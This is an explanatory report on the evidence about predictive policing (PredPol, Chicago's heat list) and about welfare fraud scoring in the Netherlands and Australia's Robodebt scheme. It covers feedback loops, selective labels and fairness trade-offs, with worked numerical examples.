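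On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods was also smallest under PredPol in five settings when the team compared their shares of police, and in six when the team compared police with recorded crime. But the distribution of patrols became less equal over time more often under PredPol than under the others.

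| Settings, out of eight, in which the gap grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of records | Hot spots, a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods, in number of police | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The gaps also grew faster with PredPol on most measures. By the last day, the hot-spot method with the longer history was the most accurate in six settings, so it might have done better in a comparison over several years.

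Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only data on aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crimes. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

The finding about White neighbourhoods needs caution because the team treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes. If past policing had exaggerated crime in Black neighbourhoods, the data would make heavy patrols there look justified. The simulation also gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported and assumed that patrols prevented no crime. It is still useful for choosing between methods, since it tested all of them under the same assumptions. It does not support the idea that going back to older maps would solve the problem.

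### The trials in Los Angeles

The best-known test with real patrols took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report.

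The algorithm predicted where crimes would happen better than the analyst did. In Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, each measured on days when officers did not have that map. But the algorithm's boxes were so small that only about one in a hundred had a target crime during its 12-hour shift.

It is less clear whether the forecasts reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues estimated that an average amount of patrolling in the algorithm's boxes prevented 4.3 crimes per division each week, a 7.4% reduction from the estimated crime rate with no patrols in the boxes. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website instead describes this as a reduction compared with patrols using the analysts' maps. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. In a later paper, the trial's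 researchers acknowledged that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts' maps.

The 7.4% also depends on comparing days with more and less patrol time, which the trial did not randomise. The random draw decided which map officers got, but they visited the boxes when they had time. On a day with many burglaries, officers probably had more calls to answer and less time for the boxes, so crime could be higher on days with less patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing. This would be confounding, which also makes hospital records misleading about treatment.

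A direct comparison of the two kinds of day avoids this problem, and the paper includes the necessary counts. In Foothill division there were 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9, respectively. These counts don't rule out a benefit, because daily variation could easily hide a difference as small as the one the researchers estimated.

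*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same trial to study arrests. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers used the algorithm's map and the trial's other days. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled when officers used the algorithm's map, but the boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%).

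This is some evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts' maps did. It can't show that either was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The trial also couldn't reveal a slow feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated at random and drew on the same crime records. But the doubling of arrests inside the boxes suggests that such a loop could develop if a police force trained its model on arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted in that case.

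George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors on the 2015 paper served on its advisory board. Their financial interest is a reason to want independent trials, though they reported several of the results that weaken the case for their product.

### Other evidence from real patrols

In *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), Ranae Jabri studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol and did not want to be named. In November 2019 its police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used in the forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes but did not send them out. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that they would have received afterwards if the list had stayed the same.

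Sending officers to the boxes reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, and she found no sign that crime moved to neighbouring boxes. But racial disparities in arrests grew. Arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall in the same way. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people for traffic incidents rose.

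Her results also show why feedback can work in either direction. The urn model assumes that patrols find crime and never prevent it. If patrols do prevent burglaries, the police will record fewer of them in that box, and later forecasts will send officers elsewhere. The forecast is then a performative prediction, and the loop corrects itself. But if officers on patrol mainly record traffic offences, the records will grow and later forecasts will send officers back. Jabri concludes that police forces should choose carefully which crimes to include.

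Other trials have been less encouraging. R Street reports that the research organisation RAND found no meaningful fall in property crime in a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where police had built their own model. *Was the pope to blame?* says a trial in Philadelphia "worked practically, but not statistically", because property crimes were so rare in small areas during a single shift. That result could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence of either success or failure. R Street also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met its strictest standard.

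A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. But predictions for small boxes rarely match a crime even when the forecast is better than the alternatives, as in Los Angeles. The more useful test is whether another way of choosing the same number of boxes would have predicted or prevented more crime.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

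In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list". The list, officially the Strategic Subject List, began in 2012 as a forecast of who was likely to be involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract the department's attention.

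R Street reports that RAND evaluated the first version and found that it did not reduce gun violence. People on the list were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested. This suggests that officers may have used the list to find suspects, though the link alone doesn't prove that being listed caused the arrests. Using the list that way does little for someone whose main risk is being shot. Arrest data also went into the scores, so any extra arrests could have made the same people look more dangerous.

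Even a perfect forecast of who would be shot would not have given the police a way to prevent it. The Camden programme had the same difficulty with patients who kept returning to hospital. A visit from a police commander may help some people and put others at more risk, and the police couldn't tell from the score who was in which group.

Focused deterrence also concentrates on people at high risk of violence, but combines a direct warning with social services and community support. R Street cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear falls in violence. The comparison suggests that the help offered matters at least as much as the accuracy of the list, though it isn't a controlled test, since the two approaches ran in different places with different people.

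Chicago ended its programme in 2019. The city's inspector general had criticised its unreliable scores, poor training, and consequences for people whose arrests never led to a conviction. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office sent deputies on repeated visits, often at night, to people, including children, whom an algorithm had flagged. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights, paid $105,000 to four of them and agreed never to run such a programme again.

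### Current use and law

Few American police forces still buy predictive policing as a separate product. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. That year Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica, and another company, SoundThinking, took over its clients and now sells forecasting as part of a larger set of tools. R Street warns that bundling the tools can make it harder for outsiders to see what the forecasts contribute.

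Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It applies to predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't cover systems like PredPol, which score places. The Oakland and Bogotá problems could therefore arise in a system the ban allows.

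Britain is expanding police use of AI, much of it for purposes other than forecasting crime. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reports on a national hub, launched in June, that is meant to speed up investigations and automate paperwork. SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*, a page from a British research network, lists predicting crime hotspots among the uses police are already trying. The government also wants a new National Police Service to buy technology centrally so that forces can adopt it faster.

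In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil liberties group Liberty calls for independent testing before police use any AI system on the public, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a regulator with the power to enforce both. Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, has warned that updated legislation could hold back progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* (2026).

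In *New inquiry* (2026), published on 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced that it would examine whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits. Buying crime forecasts centrally could make it easier to find out whether they do. Individual trials in Philadelphia and Los Angeles had too few crimes to detect a modest effect, but a national service could randomise the use of a forecast across many forces at once and record searches and arrests as well as crime.

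## Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

Benefit agencies' records of fraud, like police records of drug crime, depend on where officials have looked. Dutch authorities trained several fraud models on such records. The national tax authority used one for childcare benefits, Rotterdam used one for welfare payments, and Amsterdam tried to build one that would be fair. The records also made it hard to tell deliberate fraud from mistakes on forms.

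### The childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving this benefit in 2020. The tax authority pays parents in advance and checks their claims later, so a mistake can turn into a large debt. From 2011 politicians pushed the authority to be tougher on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

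In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to check applications for childcare benefit. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained it on correct and incorrect applications, and it gave each new application a score from 0 to 1 according to how closely it resembled the incorrect ones. The score was based on several dozen facts, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they couldn't see why those applications had scored highly. A high score could delay payment, and parents usually had to send in evidence.

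One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though the head of the benefits office said it was never enough on its own. The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, including dual nationals, although news reports often describe dual nationality as a risk factor. Officials also kept records of second nationalities and searched applications by nationality when looking for organised fraud. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that keeping those records was unlawful, and that the searches and the model's use of nationality were discriminatory. A foreign parent must live in the country lawfully to qualify for the benefit, but none of the model's indicators covered lawful residence.

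The tax authority dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority said that better public information and a better application form had led to fewer incorrect applications. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but if it is right, the old link between nationality and errors probably came largely from trouble with the forms, and improving them did more good than suspecting the people who struggled with them.

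### How much was the model's fault

A high score led to a check, but the rules and the way officials applied them caused the ruinous debts. Until 2019 the tax authority and the highest administrative court treated childcare benefit as all or nothing. Suppose a family received €9,000 and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill itself. If the parents could prove they had paid €800 but not the other €200, they might have to repay the whole €9,000. Officials also classified many parents with larger debts as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans.

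Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families went into debt, and some fell into poverty. Some also had children taken into care, though the debts may not have been the cause in every case. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

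The model was one of several ways officials chose whom to investigate. A special team set up in 2013 looked for organised fraud, mostly by targeting childcare organisations, so parents could come under suspicion because of the agency they used. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) points out that enforcement was already harsh before the model, because the tax authority had applied tough social security sanctions to the scheme. In 2017 the national ombudsman called the authority's approach disproportionately harsh. An official advisory committee later found that the authority had deliberately crossed the limits of enforcement.

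In 2024, Parliament's inquiry concluded more broadly that the state was "blind to people, blind to justice", according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). BTW Media's summary of the inquiry lists political pressure, laws that left officials little room, officials who treated signals as suspicion, and courts that upheld the results.

The law and the officials therefore seem to explain most of the severity. Under a milder law, a wrong score would have meant a delay and some paperwork for a family. A family picked because of its childcare agency could also face the same demand for repayment without any score. The model matters more for explaining who was harmed. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' finding that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as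 likely to be selected for checks. That figure covers all the authority's supervision of the benefit, so the model accounts for only some of the gap.

The data protection authority imposed fines of €2.75 million for the use of nationality (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In 2022 it imposed a further €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

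### Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some only had their documents checked, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

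Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code through public records requests. It got the training data because the city released it by accident. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships and about 20 measures of language. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of these came from caseworkers' judgements. In one field for general comments, the model used only whether the caseworker had written anything, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

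The journalists compared how often the model put different groups in the riskiest tenth. They also changed one or more characteristics of the same people and scored them again.

| Comparison | Method | How much more often flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | Changed the records | 2.2 times |
| Women against men | Changed the records | 1.25 times |
| People with money problems against others | Records as they were | More than 2 times |
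| Migrant mother against single Dutch man | Changed the records | More than 5 times |

Parents were also about twice as likely as non-parents to be in the riskiest tenth, but changing only the entry for children made a much smaller difference. Most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from other characteristics that are more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

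These results show what raised the score, but not whether the people with high scores broke the rules more often. The city refused to release investigation results broken down by group. Braun and colleagues also had to run their tests on the training data, which was not typical of the city's welfare recipients.

In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing", which may be a little harsh. The city found breaches among 21% of the people it checked at random. If "50% better" means that the model found breaches 50% more often, about 32 of every 100 people it flagged would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have been investigated without having broken one.

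In 2021 a city councillor, Richard Moti, insisted that the model's inputs and outputs were free of bias. The city paused the model that year after a critical outside audit. The city later told the journalists that its own tests had shown similar bias and that it had changed the list of variables four times. It also said it now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

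### Why past investigations can't show the fraud rate

The Rotterdam model learned from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with the 21% in random checks. Researchers call this the selective labels problem: the outcome is known only for cases that somebody chose to look at. Write s for the share of people investigated, f₁ for the rate of breaches among them and f₀ for the rate among everyone else:

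overall rate = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₀

Suppose a city has investigated 10% of its welfare recipients and found breaches in half of those cases. These breaches involve 5% of all recipients. The breach rate among the recipients it didn't investigate, f₀, could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be between 5% and 95%. Reporting that range instead of guessing a single number is called partial identification. To narrow the range, the city would need random checks or a good reason to believe that the people it didn't investigate resembled those it did.

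Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have broken a rule. The city checks men at random and finds breaches in 20% of cases. It checks women only after tip-offs, half of which are right. A model trained on these results would rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, although both groups break the rule at the same rate.

Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks, anonymous tips and sweeps of particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode area. The city would not say in detail how it had chosen the people in the data. The data should have included about 880 people under 27 but had only 52, yet being young raised the score more than any other factor. The city also retrained the model every year, so earlier scores could affect later ones, as in the urn model of police patrols.

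### Why an error isn't evidence of intent

Even random checks find breaches of the rules, many of them accidental. Dutch welfare recipients must promptly report small changes in their income or household. Rotterdam says this requirement causes many of the breaches, and many people don't understand how to comply. The training data put someone who forgot to report a new flatmate in the same category as someone who hid a second income.

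In an invented example, 1,000 people have good Dutch and 1,000 have poor Dutch, and 30 people in each group cheat. Among the honest people, 10% of those with good Dutch make a mistake on their forms, compared with 30% of those with poor Dutch.

| | Good Dutch | Poor Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People who cheat | 30 | 30 |
| Honest people who make a mistake | 97 | 291 |
| All recorded breaches | 127 | 321 |
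| Share of breaches that are deliberate | 24% | 9% |

A model that predicted breaches perfectly would rate people with poor Dutch as two and a half times as risky as people with good Dutch, though both groups are equally honest. A breach would also be weaker evidence of cheating among people with poor Dutch. Most of them would need a clearer form or a phone call rather than an investigation. To show intent, officials would need further evidence, such as forged documents or a false statement repeated after a warning.

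### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city already sent suspicious welfare applications to investigators. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to send investigators fewer applications, with real errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

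The team took extensive precautions. It used a model whose workings people can inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and limited it to 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, age, nationality and postcode. The city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte were all consulted and approved. *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, also describes training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. An investigator had to confirm that each flagged case was worth pursuing, and a different employee made the final decision.

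The Participation Council, a 15-member group that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the scoring pilot. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. But the council's objection about who bears the burden was reasonable, and better accuracy would not fully have answered it.

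The city then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts checked its selections, and the test had no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
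| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Whether the model was unfair, and to whom, depends on which row of the table is used. Flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, but applicants who weren't Dutch were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city chose to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

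### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the team made some past cases count for more than others. A common version of this method gives each case in group g with result y the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants needed investigating, which is half of all applicants. The 40 Western applicants who needed investigating each get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25, and the 60 non-Western ones each get 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83. The weights are swapped for applicants with nothing to investigate. With these weights, half of each group appears to need investigating, so the model gains nothing from facts that are only proxies for nationality.

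On the test data, reweighting nearly eliminated the gap in wrongful flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned that balancing one characteristic might not remove bias against groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women. Reweighting also can't correct wrong labels. If caseworkers had misjudged some groups in the past, it would only change how much those judgements counted.

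### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before, and they were hardly more likely to need investigating than the people caseworkers used to pick. The bias also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than others.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Its scores were therefore too high for ordinary applicants, and a higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the change in bias harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% gap would not quite be statistically significant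 by the usual standard.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers, whose choices the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. They have a point, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. But the model had not performed better than the caseworkers, so the city had little reason to use it on more applicants. The pilot also measured only who got flagged and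 whether the flags were right, so the savings and avoided debts remained projections.

### Random checks and what they cost

Checking people at random would give a city an honest estimate of how common breaches are, and would spread the burden evenly. But the estimate has a price. To measure a rate p to within d, with 95% confidence, a city needs a sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 21% and a margin of three percentage points, the sample would need about 710 people, around 560 of whom would have done nothing wrong. Measuring the gap between two groups to within the same margin would take about 1,420 people from each group.

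Using random checks alone would also mean more needless investigations for every breach found. If 21% of random checks found a breach, a city would have to check 1,000 people to find 210 breaches. A model that was truly 50% better would find as many in about 670 checks, sparing about 330 people who had done nothing wrong. This is a reason to use scoring, but the people still investigated needlessly would come disproportionately from the groups the model ranked high.

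A sensible compromise is to choose a small share of cases at random, record them separately, and use them to test any model. Rotterdam made random checks, but it put the results into the training data with the rest. A city could also make checks less unpleasant by starting with documents and correcting innocent mistakes without a penalty. Dutch cities may not be free to waive penalties, since Amsterdam says the national system obliges them to impose them.

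### Compensation and fraud scoring in 2026

The government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation from parents by the end of 2025. It has recognised just over 42,000 parents as victims, according to a debate published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. According to government answers on the senate's site (Eerste Kamer (2026)), each victim receives at least €30,000, about 60% received exactly that, and the total budget is €11.3 billion.

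The number of parents compensated is a poor count of those the scandal harmed, because many of these payments may have gone to the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file, and it won't ask for the money back.

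Other victims are still waiting. The government wants to offer extra compensation by the end of 2027 to everyone entitled to it. But the foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of all cases in which children were taken into care is not going ahead for now. In October the government sent parliament a bill that sets clearer steps and deadlines for the support parents get from their municipalities, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

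Dutch authorities have cut back on fraud scoring, at least in the best-known cases. More than a hundred municipalities used a crude spreadsheet called the fraud scorecard over two decades, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, but it is no longer in use. The official register lists Smart Check as out of use. Rotterdam was working on a replacement for its model in 2023 but would not share the details. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions, while Amnesty opposes using AI for these decisions at all.

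Amsterdam now plans to distinguish more sharply between deliberate misuse and mistakes, according to a policy paper from Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government. De Zwart had suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city hasn't done that, but according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, it has used an algorithm since July 2025 to pick out applications that qualify for relief from local taxes, with an employee making the final decision.

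## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for welfare payments it said they should not have received. Under the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, a computer divided each person's yearly earnings by 26 and compared the result with what that person had reported. As in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, people who couldn't produce the right evidence ended up in debt, but Robodebt used no risk scores or machine learning.

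### How a gap became a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays them, and the more they earn, the less they receive. The tax office had a record of each person's annual earnings. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two records to find people who had under-reported their earnings.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, known as income averaging. The department divided a person's earnings for the year evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department inferred that they had under-reported and invited them to send evidence that their report was right. If they didn't show this, the department demanded repayment.

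Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings each time. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so all 13 reports look false.

To turn the gap into a debt, assume a simple benefit rule with invented figures. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. On the averaged income, the person should have received A$425 less each fortnight:

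0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 425

13 × 425 = A$5,525

Now take a second person who earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefits for 13 of them and reports no earnings.

| | Lost a job | Hid earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings in tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Earnings reported while on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |
| Real earnings per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Debt under income averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
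| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The department could see only the first two rows, which are identical. Write ȳ for the averaged earnings, y for what someone really earned in a fortnight and r for what they reported:

ȳ − r = (ȳ − y) + (y − r)

The first bracket is the part of the gap that comes from irregular work, and the second is the part from misreporting. The department knew the total but not the size of each part, and it attributed the whole gap to misreporting. That is correct only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight.

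The two records show only that the overpayment was between zero and A$7,150. The person would owe the full A$7,150 if they had earned the whole A$26,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefits, because they would then have been entitled to nothing. The A$5,525 figure is a guess within that range.

Steady earnings are an especially bad assumption for people on benefits, many of whom claim because their work has stopped or become irregular. Peter Whiteford, an Australian National University professor who wrote an expert report on the scheme, makes this point in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. Students were particularly likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. If a student worked full-time before starting a course, the scheme could spread those wages over months of study.

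### Who had to prove what

A gap between two records is a good reason to ask someone to explain it, but under Robodebt the government treated people who couldn't explain the gap as though they had admitted owing money. The scheme covered payments back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed.

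A failure to reply can also have several causes. In an invented example, the department writes to 1,000 people, of whom 200 were overpaid. If 30% of the other 800 never see the letter or can't find their payslips, the department will raise debts against 240 people who owe nothing. Even if it also raises debts against all 200 who were overpaid, more than half of its debts will be false.

The government collected the money by reducing people's later benefits, taking their tax refunds, recovering money from their bank accounts and using private debt collectors. The Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the class action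 against the scheme, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Beach also writes that many deaths connected to the debts have been documented.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's conclusion that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

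### Why better software would not have helped

The mistake was to treat a discrepancy as proof of one cause when there were at least two possible causes. This could occur even when the tax data was accurate, as in the example above, where the yearly total is correct to the dollar. The calculation itself was simple enough to do by hand.

A machine-learning model given the same two numbers would have had the same problem, because no method can tell apart two people whose records are identical. With more facts, such as a person's occupation, a model might have estimated how likely that person was to have worked irregularly. That estimate could have helped the department decide whom to ask first, but the department would still have needed payslips or bank statements to find out what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

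Training a model on the department's debt records could have made matters worse. People who failed to disprove a debt would have been recorded as overpaid, so the model would have learned to associate irregular work with cheating. Rotterdam's welfare model had a similar weakness, since its training data came from people the city had chosen to investigate.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them and publish the rules so that independent experts can check them. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. Publishing the rules would probably have helped, because anyone who knows how casual work is paid could have spotted the flaw in averaging. Whiteford warned about it in 2017. In ANU Reporter's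 *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

### The legal advice

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The law based benefits on what people actually earned or received each fortnight. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

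According to the Royal Commission's account, which Beach quotes, a briefing in February 2015 told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison, who had said publicly that he wanted to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

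By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department started it again. But the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, including by claiming that the 2014 legal advice was about a different proposal. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister then in charge of the scheme, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

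People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly won rulings that averaging could not establish a debt. The department could have learned from these rulings that its inference was failing, but it kept using averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging process broke social security law. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone that November. It later cancelled the existing debts and promised refunds.

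The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. In March 2026 it found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It didn't refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly.

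### How much of the government's defence survived

The Cabinet proposal presented the scheme as a continuation of existing practice. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, still calls averaging a longstanding practice and says the anti-corruption investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. It accepted that the department had used averaging before, but said the department had never used it in the way the scheme proposed. Long use of averaging doesn't make it accurate for people with irregular earnings.

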